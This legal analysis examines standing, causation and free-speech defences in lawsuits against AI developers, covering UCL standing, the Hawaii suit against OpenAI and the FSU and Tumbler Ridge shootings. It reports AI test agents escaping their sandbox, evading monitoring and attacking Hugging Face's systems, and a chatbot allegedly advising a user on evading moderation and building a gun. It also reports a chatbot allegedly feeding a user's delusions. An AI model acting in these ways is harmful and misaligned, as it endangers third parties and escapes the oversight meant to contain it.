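California restricted private suits under its Unfair Competition Law (UCL) in response to abuse. In the early 2000s a Beverly Hills law firm sued large numbers of car repair shops and restaurants over minor violations, then pressed them to settle for cash. The firm didn't need a client who had lost anything. In 2004 voters passed Proposition 64, which allows a private UCL suit only if the plaintiff "has suffered injury in fact and has lost money or property" because of the practice.

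The loss can be small. In *Kwikset*, the case about locks falsely labeled as American-made, the California Supreme Court said that buyers lose money if they pay for something they would not otherwise have bought, or pay more than they otherwise would have. The court gave other examples of economic injury, such as having to make an otherwise unnecessary purchase.

Hugging Face could easily meet this test if it spent money investigating the July attack and repairing its systems. A ChatGPT subscriber might also meet it by showing that they paid for the service because they believed a false statement about how OpenAI tests its agents. But someone who has never dealt with a developer and only fears that a future model will help a terrorist start an epidemic has lost no money or property, even if the fear is reasonable.

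Proposition 64 requires plaintiffs to have already lost something, but they need not show that they will suffer the catastrophe they want to prevent. A plaintiff with a modest past loss can therefore ask for an order about future conduct, provided that the practice it wants the court to stop caused the loss.

### What federal courts require

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes. A federal plaintiff must show an injury that is concrete, affects the plaintiff personally, and has happened or is imminent. The injury must also be traceable to the defendant, and a court order must be likely to remedy it.

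The leading case on future harm is *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people abroad. Some had spent money to avoid this, for example by flying overseas to talk in person. The US Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. It held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that their fear depended on a chain of guesses about whom the government would target, which legal power it would use and whether a judge would approve. Their travel costs didn't give them standing either, because people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is too speculative.

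In a *Clapper* footnote, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead of requiring harm that is certainly impending, and it unanimously repeated that alternative the next year in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*. The difference could matter a great deal in AI cases, because a plaintiff might persuade a judge that another escape by a developer's agents is a substantial risk, even though hardly anyone could prove that an AI catastrophe is certainly impending.

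In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of harm that never came about isn't enough for damages. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The 1,853 people whose misleading reports it had sent to businesses could seek damages. The other 6,332 couldn't, because the false information about them had stayed in TransUnion's files. The Court said that a risk of future harm can still support a request for an injunction if it is sufficiently imminent and substantial.

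A past injury doesn't automatically entitle a federal plaintiff to an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could sue for damages. He couldn't get an order restricting chokeholds, however, because he couldn't show that officers were likely to choke him again. By the same reasoning, a company that an AI agent hacked in July might have to show that it is likely to be targeted again before a federal judge could order the developer to change its testing.

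Federal judges have applied these rules to AI companies in less dramatic disputes. Two news organizations that had published more than 400,000 articles sued OpenAI over its use of their work. The judge dismissed the case because they lacked standing to seek either damages or an injunction, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024). In a privacy suit over Google's Gemini, the plaintiffs listed sensitive information that the system "could have" reached but didn't identify any that it had used. The court held that this wasn't a concrete injury, Inside Class Actions reports.

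### The attempt to stop ChatGPT in Hawaii

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer living in Hawaii, sued OpenAI on May 6, 2025, asking a federal court to keep the company out of the state (case number 1:25-cv-00191). He represented himself. He explained in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he sued after trying for two years, without success, to interest state legislators in AI safety.

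Hunt wanted OpenAI to stop offering its products in Hawaii until it adopted safety measures that he said the company had endorsed. One was spending 20% of its computing resources on safety research, as it had earlier promised. His amended complaint made five claims: public nuisance, defective design, failure to warn, negligent design, and breach of Hawaii's public trust doctrine, under which the state must protect natural resources. He didn't bring a consumer protection claim or rely on a weapons statute.

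OpenAI replied that the plaintiff hadn't alleged a sufficient injury and that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). It also argued that regulating AI is a political question for Congress and the president.

In September 2025, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*. Hunt had described warnings from AI experts and OpenAI's own leaders, but the harms he predicted for Hawaii were lost jobs, disruption to tourism, misuse of Hawaiian culture and similar problems. The judge emphasized the words "could", "may" and "potential" in these allegations, none of which described something that had happened to Hunt or was about to.

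Hunt also failed to show that AI threatened him differently from other residents. He pointed to his expertise in AI safety and argued that Hawaii's state courts let people with such expertise sue, but the judge answered that federal courts have a stricter rule. The judge quoted *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), an earlier California case about AI's dangers, in which a federal judge told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting."

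The injunction Hunt wanted might also not have made Hawaii's residents any safer, because other companies could have kept offering similar systems there if OpenAI had to leave. The four nonprofits suing in California have partly dealt with this objection by suing five developers together. Developers outside the case could still continue offering their systems, but an order against most of the leading American companies would reduce the danger more than one against OpenAI alone.

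The judge permanently dismissed only the public trust claim, because that doctrine binds the state, not private companies. The judge did not decide whether AI regulation is a political question, and allowed Hunt to refile the other four claims. Hunt filed a new complaint and asked for an injunction, and on October 9 the judge ordered OpenAI to respond, according to Law360's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). OpenAI again argued that possible future harms to Hawaii weren't an injury and that stopping one company wouldn't remedy them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). Published reports do not make clear how the judge ruled on Hunt's second attempt.

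*Hunt* is a warning to anyone who wants to sue over AI risk in general, but it is less relevant to a plaintiff with a real loss. Hunt sued more than a year before the Hugging Face attack and had no comparable incident to cite.

### Groups that divert their resources

The nonprofits suing in California allege that advances in AI forced them to divert resources from planned work to deal with new threats from the developers' systems, according to Dino (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*. If a court accepts that they have already suffered a loss in this way, they don't have to wait for a catastrophe to sue.

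The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). The insurer Aetna had a policy of discouraging its network doctors from referring patients to out-of-network providers, and threatened to drop doctors who did so too often. The association, which represents doctors, said that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy, including by advising members. Two lower courts ruled that this didn't count as lost money or property. The Supreme Court disagreed, because an organization pays for its employees' time and can't use the hours they spend on one problem for anything else.

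The decision sets limits meant to keep groups from gaining the right to sue just by spending money. The organization must have had a genuine mission before the dispute, and the practice must threaten that mission. The costs must be separate from the lawsuit and preparations for it, so a group can't sue based on what it paid lawyers to write the complaint. It also can't rely on its members' losses, which the California Supreme Court had already ruled out for UCL cases in *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Superior Court* (2009).

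A year after *Aetna*, the US Supreme Court took a much stricter line in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations that opposed abortion challenged FDA decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The associations said the decisions had led them to spend money on studies, petitions and public education. All nine justices ruled against them. The Court said that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something it opposes.

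The Court didn't rule out every claim by an organization. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), it had allowed a suit by a group that helped people find housing, after a landlord lied to the group's Black tester about whether apartments were available. The Court explained in 2024 that the lies had directly interfered with the group's counseling service, and that spending money to oppose the landlord's policies would not have been enough to let the group sue.

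To compare the two rules, suppose two employees of a consumer group drop their usual work for six weeks because of a developer's AI agents. Each earns $1,500 a week, so this costs the group $18,000 in wages.

| What the employees did | UCL suit in a California court | Suit in federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a security guide for small charities after agents attacked several of them | Probably enough | Probably not enough |
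| Restored the group's own database after an agent broke into it | Enough | Enough for damages; an injunction also needs a real threat of another attack |
| Planned for an epidemic that a future model might cause | Doubtful | Not enough |
| Researched and drafted the lawsuit | Not enough | Not enough |

The nonprofits probably need a loss like the one in the first row. Public Citizen has campaigned for consumers since the 1970s, so a court is unlikely to think the group invented its mission to sue AI companies. The Alliance for Secure AI could face the objection that it planned to respond to AI dangers anyway. It could answer with *Aetna*, where advising doctors about insurers was also part of the medical association's ordinary work. The Alliance would still have to identify the specific work it gave up.

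The larger difficulty is matching the loss to the practice. If Public Citizen's staff spent the summer helping people respond to attacks by escaped agents, the wages it paid them might entitle it to challenge careless testing. It is much less clear that those wages would entitle it to challenge recursive self-improvement or the pursuit of superintelligence, since neither practice necessarily caused the attacks. The nonprofits could say they are also spending money to prepare the public for more powerful systems, but their case is weakest when they are responding to harm that hasn't happened.

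Another nonprofit, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California state court over the Hugging Face attack alone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Suing over a past event makes it easier to connect a loss to the conduct. If the group is relying on the UCL, it must still show a loss of its own.

### Why the nonprofits sued in a state court

Article III doesn't bind state courts, so the nonprofits had good reason to file in San Francisco Superior Court. A judge there has to follow *Aetna*, whereas a federal judge would apply *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* even to a claim under California law. Hunt faced the stricter federal test because he chose a federal court, which he thought suited a problem that crosses state lines.

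The developers may argue that the two tests are the same. Voters declared in the findings of Proposition 64 that they wanted to stop lawyers from suing without a client who had been injured "under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution." *Kwikset* also gave the phrase "injury in fact" its federal meaning, and *Aetna* drew partly on federal decisions. On this argument, if the US Supreme Court has since said that diverting resources usually isn't an injury, then diverting resources no longer satisfies the UCL.

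That is a serious argument for the California Supreme Court, but it shouldn't succeed before a trial judge. *Aetna* interprets a state statute, and lower courts in California must follow it until the Supreme Court of California overrules it. The nonprofits can also argue that voters adopted the federal rule as it stood in 2004, when federal courts often let organizations sue over diverted resources.

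The developers probably couldn't solve this problem by moving the case to federal court. A defendant generally can't remove a case from its home state's courts merely because the plaintiffs are from another state, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. They would need to find a federal question in a complaint based on state law.

Even if the developers found a way to move the case to federal court, they would have to argue that the nonprofits have standing there, because the party that moves a case has to show that the federal court can hear it. If the nonprofits lack standing, the federal judge usually sends the case back to state court, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Polo v. Innovations International* (2016), and the developers would have lost months.

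### What executives' estimates show about imminence

The nonprofits also rely on AI executives' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disaster. That would be an enormous risk in most lawsuits, but imminence depends on when the harm will come as well as how likely it is, and his estimate has no timeframe.

Without a deadline, a 25% chance of disaster could mean very different yearly risks. If the chance is the same every year and the total over *n* years is 25%, the chance in any one year is 1 − 0.75^(1/*n*). That is about 5.6% over five years, 1.4% over twenty and 0.6% over fifty. A court would also have to ask how much of that risk an order against the defendants would remove.

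These numbers may still be large enough to support a lawsuit. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let an environmental group challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The rule gave each person a roughly 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer. But the group had nearly half a million members, so the rule could be expected to cause cancer in two to four of them.

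Unlike the nonprofits, that group had a probability based on measurements. Scientists could estimate how much of the chemical would escape, how much ozone it would destroy and how many more cancers would follow. Amodei's 25% is one informed person's judgment about an event with no precedent. Public Citizen has had trouble with this kind of proof before. In 2008 the same appeals court dismissed its challenge to a federal rule on tire pressure warnings because its statistics didn't show that the rule would substantially increase its members' risk of injury.

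The other quotations are weaker evidence of imminence. Platkin LLP cites a Google DeepMind paper that says human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity". The date applies only to the technology's arrival. Anthropic's stock market filing is more formal than an interview, but it describes how large a catastrophe could be. Companies also routinely tell investors about remote dangers so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned.

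Sam Altman's remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" has more obvious problems as evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint takes it from a 2024 Stanford article. In Scientific American, Hunt quotes a fuller version, in which Altman says AI will "sort of" lead to the end of the world, and concedes that he was probably joking. Altman made the remark in June 2015, about six months before OpenAI was founded. Courts normally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, but OpenAI could object that this one wasn't its own. The remark was also eleven years old when the nonprofits sued, which makes it poor proof that disaster is about to happen.

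Some developers might argue that such estimates are guesses or salesmanship. That could be a good argument against standing, though it would embarrass a company whose executives have repeated the estimates to legislators and investors.

The fact that the danger would fall on everyone also does not by itself bar a suit. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the US Supreme Court said that many people can share a concrete injury without losing the right to sue over it. Death in an epidemic is a concrete and personal injury, even if millions of other people die too. The main weakness in a suit over catastrophic risk is therefore that the harm is uncertain.

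Records of past incidents are better evidence that another incident will happen soon. If a developer's agents have escaped dozens of times in a year, and the developer is still running similar tests with similar precautions, another escape is a realistic prospect. This supports a court order about those tests, but it is much weaker support for the claim that a model not yet built will cause a catastrophe.

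The executives' estimates may help the nonprofits more in suing over losses they have already suffered. Under *Aetna*, the nonprofits must show that they spent money to respond to a threat to their mission. A developer may say that the nonprofits exaggerated the threat to justify a lawsuit. They can reply that they took the warnings seriously because the companies' own executives gave them.

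## Whether the developer caused the harm

A plaintiff with standing must still connect the developer's conduct to the harm. This is usually much harder when someone uses a model to commit a crime than when the developer's own agent does the damage. A developer can blame a gunman who asked its chatbot about ammunition, but OpenAI had no outside criminal to blame for the attack on Hugging Face.

A state can win penalties over a deceptive advertisement without proving that the advertisement injured anyone. But a practice is unfair only if it causes injury or is likely to, and a company is responsible for a public nuisance only if it helped create the nuisance. Florida also wants damages from OpenAI for negligence and defective design, so it has to show that OpenAI's conduct led to actual harm.

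### When someone else commits the crime

In California, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, a test that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) takes from *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). Conduct usually fails this test if the same harm would have happened without it.

The harm must also be closely enough related to the conduct to justify liability, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. This depends largely on whether the defendant could have foreseen that general kind of harm, even if not the details.

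Another person's crime can break the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm if nobody could have expected the crime. It doesn't break the link if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its master key on the front desk can't escape liability by pointing out that a thief used it.

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him, and one of them forced another car off the road, killing the driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest had foreseeably encouraged reckless driving.

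A company generally has no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime if it did nothing to increase the danger. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a psychotherapist that he planned to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens.

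Much therefore depends on how a court describes a chatbot case. If OpenAI's wrong was giving a gunman useful answers, the case resembles *Weirum*. If its wrong was failing to call the police, the plaintiff needs an exception like the one in *Tarasoff*.

### The gun cases

Gun litigation is the closest comparison, because plaintiffs have already used unfair-practice law against companies whose lawful products criminals misuse.

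In *In re Firearm Cases* (2005), a group of California cities and counties sued the gun industry under the UCL and nuisance law. They argued that manufacturers and distributors kept supplying dealers whose guns often turned up in crimes, and that the companies could have used government tracing data to identify those dealers and insist on safer sales.

The California Court of Appeal ruled for the manufacturers and distributors without a trial. The cities' experts thought better practices would keep guns from criminals, but the cities had no evidence connecting any company's conduct to a particular illegal purchase or shooting. A gun's appearance in the tracing data didn't show that its dealer had done anything wrong.

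The decision is a serious warning for the states suing OpenAI, because the cities lost for lack of a causal link even though public prosecutors can bring a UCL case without being injured themselves. Plaintiffs suing AI developers may have much better evidence, though. A gunmaker usually sells to a distributor and never learns who ends up with the gun, while a chatbot company may have a record of every question a user asked and every answer the model gave.

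Plaintiffs did better in *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International* (2019). In 2012 a young man used a Bushmaster rifle to kill 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Families of nine victims sued the companies that made and sold the rifle. They alleged that the companies violated the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act by advertising the rifle for military-style attacks.

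The Connecticut Supreme Court dismissed most of the families' claims but let that one proceed, by four votes to three. It held that people could sue under the act without having dealt with the companies, and could recover for physical injuries. The families could argue that the gunman would have killed fewer people if the marketing hadn't led him to choose such an effective weapon. They didn't have to show that the advertisements had made him decide to attack.

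The court warned that proving causation might be a "Herculean task." No jury decided the question, because insurers for Remington, the rifle's maker, settled the case for $73 million in 2022.

*Soto* supports Florida's argument that unfair-practice law protects bystanders as well as customers, but it is less helpful on causation. The families said that aggressive advertisements had influenced the gunman's choice of weapon, whereas Florida complains that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe. Advertising ChatGPT as safe might persuade people to use it, but would be unlikely to encourage them to shoot anyone. *Soto* would better support a suit against a developer that promoted its model as a tool for breaking into computers.

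#### The federal shield for gunmakers

The families in *Soto* also had to overcome the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. Congress passed it in October 2005, eight months after the Californian cities lost. It blocks most civil suits against gunmakers and dealers over harm caused by a criminal's misuse of a gun.

An exception applies if the company knowingly violated a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. The Connecticut court held that a general unfair-practice statute qualified. Federal appeals courts have read the exception more narrowly. In *Ileto v. Glock* (2009), for example, the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to California's general negligence and nuisance statutes.

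AI developers have no equivalent shield, so a plaintiff can sue one for negligence or nuisance alone, without showing that it knowingly violated a statute about selling AI. Free speech law and internet law may give developers other defenses. But the cities in *In re Firearm Cases* lost before the gun industry had its shield, so AI plaintiffs must still prove causation.

Legislators can also make causation easier to prove. A 2022 California statute requires gun companies to take reasonable precautions and provides that a third party's crime doesn't by itself prevent liability. California has no such rule for AI companies.

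### How much help makes a company responsible

Some plaintiffs accuse developers of aiding and abetting a crime, which requires more than carelessness. Two unanimous US Supreme Court decisions make this claim hard to win against a company that serves the general public.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an antiterrorism statute because the group had used their platforms to recruit members and raise money. The family alleged that the companies knew this and did too little to stop it.

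The Court held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrongdoing. The companies had treated the Islamic State like their billions of other users, and their recommendation software had matched its videos with interested viewers as it did with any other videos. The family hadn't alleged that the attacker used the platforms to plan the attack. The Court left room for liability in other cases, for example where a company gives a wrongdoer unusual help or has a closer connection to the crime.

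In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico tried to use the exception to the gun shield by alleging that seven American manufacturers had aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers supplying Mexican cartels. The Court rejected the suit because Mexico hadn't identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted. The manufacturers mostly sold to independent distributors, and failing to police dealers further down the chain didn't make them participants in those dealers' crimes. The Court didn't decide whether the manufacturers had proximately caused the violence in Mexico.

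A chatbot that helps plan a shooting is more closely connected to the crime than Twitter was to the nightclub attack, because it composes an answer to the attacker's question. But the chatbot would give a similar answer to a hunter or a novelist, so OpenAI can argue that the company gave the attacker no special help. That argument becomes much weaker once employees know what a particular user is planning.

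These decisions don't settle Florida's case. The Florida Attorney General writes that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters, but none of the complaint's ten counts is for aiding and abetting. Negligence, nuisance and unfair-practice law can apply to a company that never meant to help a criminal. OpenAI will probably still cite the two decisions, because they show how reluctant the Supreme Court is to blame a business for what a few of its customers do.

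### The Florida State University shooting

Florida's main example is an attack at Florida State University on April 17, 2025, in which two people died. The state says that Phoenix Ikner, the student prosecutors charged, had asked ChatGPT how many people he would need to kill to become notorious, and had also asked about ammunition and when the student union was busiest. It also says that less than a day before the attack he asked what would happen if there were a shooting at the university, and that minutes before it ChatGPT gave him instructions for operating a Glock handgun.

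OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT gave factual answers widely available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity (Fortune, 2026). If Ikner would have found the same facts with a search engine and done the same thing, ChatGPT's answers didn't cause the deaths.

Florida has to consider each answer separately. In the only answer about busy times that Florida quotes, ChatGPT recommended Friday evenings, but the shooting was on a Thursday, so that answer probably didn't determine when the gunman attacked. Martin (2026) reports in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that, according to state authorities, ChatGPT also gave him other information about the time and place that would maximize victims. The ammunition advice matters only if he acted on it.

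The instructions for the Glock are stronger evidence because the shooter asked for them minutes before he started shooting, when he had little time to look elsewhere. Florida could also use the argument from *Soto* that without the advice he would still have attacked but shot fewer people. To prove this, the state would need evidence of how he used the advice, such as his search history, purchases and movements that day.

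The other major issue is what OpenAI knew. The widow of Tiru Chabba, who died in the attack, is suing the company in federal court. She alleges, according to CyberScoop, that Ikner's questions, taken together, revealed that he might be planning violence at his own university. OpenAI says it couldn't have known. If no employee saw the conversations, the widow will have to argue that a careful company would have built software to detect the pattern. Such software could wrongly flag people, since many harmless users ask how guns work or when a building is crowded.

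Some of Florida's other examples are weaker on causation. The state says ChatGPT told the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which he could easily have looked up. In the murder of two University of South Florida students, ChatGPT allegedly gave advice on disposing of bodies. If the killer asked only after the murders, the advice can't have caused them, though it could have helped him avoid arrest.

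Statistics might show that chatbots cause more violence even if nobody can tell which attacks they caused. Suppose 10 users would commit shootings in a year if a chatbot refused to discuss weapons, but 12 do when it answers. The chance that the chatbot caused any particular shooting is then two in 12, or about 17%. On those numbers alone, no victim could show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the shooting that harmed them, because it would have to more than double the number of shootings. A state could plausibly argue in a public nuisance case that it only needs to prove the two extra shootings, but after *In re Firearm Cases* a California court would want solid evidence for the numbers.

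### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The evidence that OpenAI knew about a particular user is much stronger in the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and six people at the school, then herself, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

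OpenAI had banned her account the previous June after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police but decided against it, and she later opened a second account. Edelson, a law firm representing victims' families, says the complaints allege that about 12 employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm and that the company's leaders overruled them.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone. It says it is not like a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The therapist's duty under *Tarasoff* may not fit well even if ChatGPT resembles a therapist, because a general interest in gun violence doesn't identify a victim.

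Even if OpenAI had a duty, the families would still have to show that a warning would have prevented the shooting almost eight months later. The police would have had to take the report seriously, find a lawful way to intervene, and succeed in stopping the shooter. If each step had a 70% chance of success given the ones before it, all three would have about a 34% chance of succeeding. Each step would need about an 80% chance for the warning to have probably prevented the shooting.

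A court can only estimate those chances by learning what local police, schools and health services knew and could have done. OpenAI has argued that the suits belong in Canada because much of this evidence on causation is there, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts and urged her more than 500 times to get professional help, Bot Mutiny reports. It says her use fell by more than 90% after she complained about a new version and said she would switch to another AI model. If she did most of her later planning elsewhere, the case against ChatGPT would be considerably weaker.

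But one useful answer could matter more than 1,800 refusals. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's moderation and make a 3D-printed gun. The refusals could also hurt OpenAI, since they suggest that its software repeatedly detected something alarming in her requests.

OpenAI raised a similar defense in the suit over Adam Raine's suicide. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to prove what caused a death, but it doesn't rule out that the chatbot made things worse.

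### Rulings so far

By early December 2026, no court had publicly decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these shootings. In Florida, a federal judge had only sent the state's case back to state court. OpenAI had moved to dismiss the widow's suit, she had responded, and a survivor, Reese Gourley, had filed another suit in August, according to Cross (2026) in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

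In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3 to seal the conversations quoted in the complaints, apart from narrow redactions. The ruling does not address liability, but it will let outsiders check OpenAI's claim that the plaintiffs quoted selectively.

In April, another federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let a suit over a murder and suicide continue. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was conspiring against him. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and hers sued in a California state court. OpenAI wanted the federal case dismissed or paused because of the state one. Seeborg refused, without deciding whether ChatGPT had caused either death. One reason was that proving the model caused Adams' death might be different from proving it caused her son's suicide, according to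 The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

The federal suit relies on the UCL as well as negligence, according to Mealey's *Colorado River Doesn't Require Abstention In OpenAI Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions and self-harm. A search engine would be much less likely to do that. This theory of causation differs from Florida's account of the university shooting because the estate doesn't need to show that ChatGPT gave Soelberg information he couldn't have found elsewhere.

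In April a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). He had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend. Edelson, which also represents her, says OpenAI's software had shut down his account for content about mass casualty weapons, but an employee restored it. She then reported him to OpenAI by name. The judge could act before deciding who had caused the earlier harassment, because the danger came from a known person with a known account.

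### When the developer's own agent does the damage

In the Hugging Face case, the factual link is much shorter. OpenAI ran the agents on its own machines, and the agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack wouldn't have happened without the test.

A plaintiff who accuses OpenAI of careless testing has to show that the carelessness caused the attack. This means comparing what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had run the same test with reasonable precautions. OpenAI thinks its late-August monitoring would have caught the agents in time but is less sure about the July version, so a plaintiff would need experts to test the July version on the records of the attack.

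An alert would have prevented the harm only if it also led somebody to stop the test. OpenAI could argue that another alert might have changed nothing, because its leaders missed the significance of the traffic on July 4. A court is unlikely to accept that argument, because a company shouldn't escape liability for one careless act by saying it would have been careless again. The court should instead ask what a competent security team would have done with a day's notice.

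Closing the first hole sooner would not have been enough, because the agents found a new way to reach the internet after OpenAI rebuilt the service they had been using. A plaintiff therefore shouldn't rely only on OpenAI's failure to do so. It would be more convincing to argue that OpenAI should have suspended the tests until it understood how the agents had escaped.

Foreseeability also favors the plaintiff. OpenAI may not have foreseen the exact flaws that its agents would combine, but the agents were trying to break into software and had already reached the internet without permission. An attack on someone else's computers is the obvious danger of such a test. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat even unexpected AI behavior as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

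AB 316, the California statute that stops developers from blaming an AI's autonomy, still lets them dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was partly at fault. OpenAI could therefore point to the exposed Hugging Face login credentials. In a negligence case, that might reduce what OpenAI owes, but it probably wouldn't excuse the attack, because exposed credentials don't make an attack unforeseeable.

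The public record leaves important facts open in all three cases:

| Case | What the company knew | What safeguards existed | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida State University | Did software flag the gunman's questions, or did an employee read them, before the attack? | Could ChatGPT assess a series of questions together? | Would he have attacked, or shot as many people, without its answers? |
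| Tumbler Ridge | What did employees conclude in June 2025, and did anyone notice the second account? | How did OpenAI try to keep banned users from returning? | Would police have acted on a warning and prevented the shooting? |
| Hugging Face | Who knew that agents had reached the internet, and whom did they tell? | Which monitoring tools could OpenAI have used, and why were they off? | Would a competent response to an earlier alert have stopped the agents in time? |

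Causation is harder to prove when the harm is further removed from the attack. Hugging Face could easily connect the cost of its investigation to the attack. But suppose the agents reached data containing a customer's password, and months later a thief used it to empty the customer's bank account. The customer would have to show that the thief got the password because of the attack, not from one of many other leaks, and that such a theft was foreseeable.

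A criminal can also direct an agent that does most of the work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with people stepping in at only a few points. Anthropic could blame the hackers in a way that OpenAI can't after the Hugging Face attack. But Anthropic would find it harder to argue that Claude had only supplied information the hackers could have found elsewhere, because the model carried out much of the attack. A victim would still have to show that reasonable safeguards would have stopped the hackers, and that the hackers couldn't have just switched to another capable model.

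## Free speech and platform immunity

A plaintiff who can prove a violation and causation may still lose to a federal defense. The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from punishing protected speech. It also applies to private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages is using government power. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from liability for content that someone else supplied.

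A developer can plead both Section 230 immunity and free speech, but a good argument for one may weaken the other. For Section 230, it has to argue that a chatbot's answer came from somebody else, while for free speech it has to argue that the answer is its own expression, or at least something users have a right to read.

### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

The best-known ruling arose from the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies. Her claims included product defects and violations of Florida's consumer protection law. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims.

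In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. She agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men it couldn't legally serve. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The company compared the output to video game characters and social media posts, which the Constitution protects. Conway said it hadn't explained why words "strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that they are "at this stage".

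She also let the product liability claims continue to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, such as a missing age check, rather than the ideas in its conversations.

Conway left the main question open, and the parties settled in January 2026 before she or an appeals court could answer it. Other judges don't have to follow her order. The free speech group FIRE calls her analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. On the other side, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the court that a model's output isn't speech because the model generates text statistically, without human intent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had similarly questioned in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) whether a platform that handed its editorial decisions to AI would still be expressing itself.

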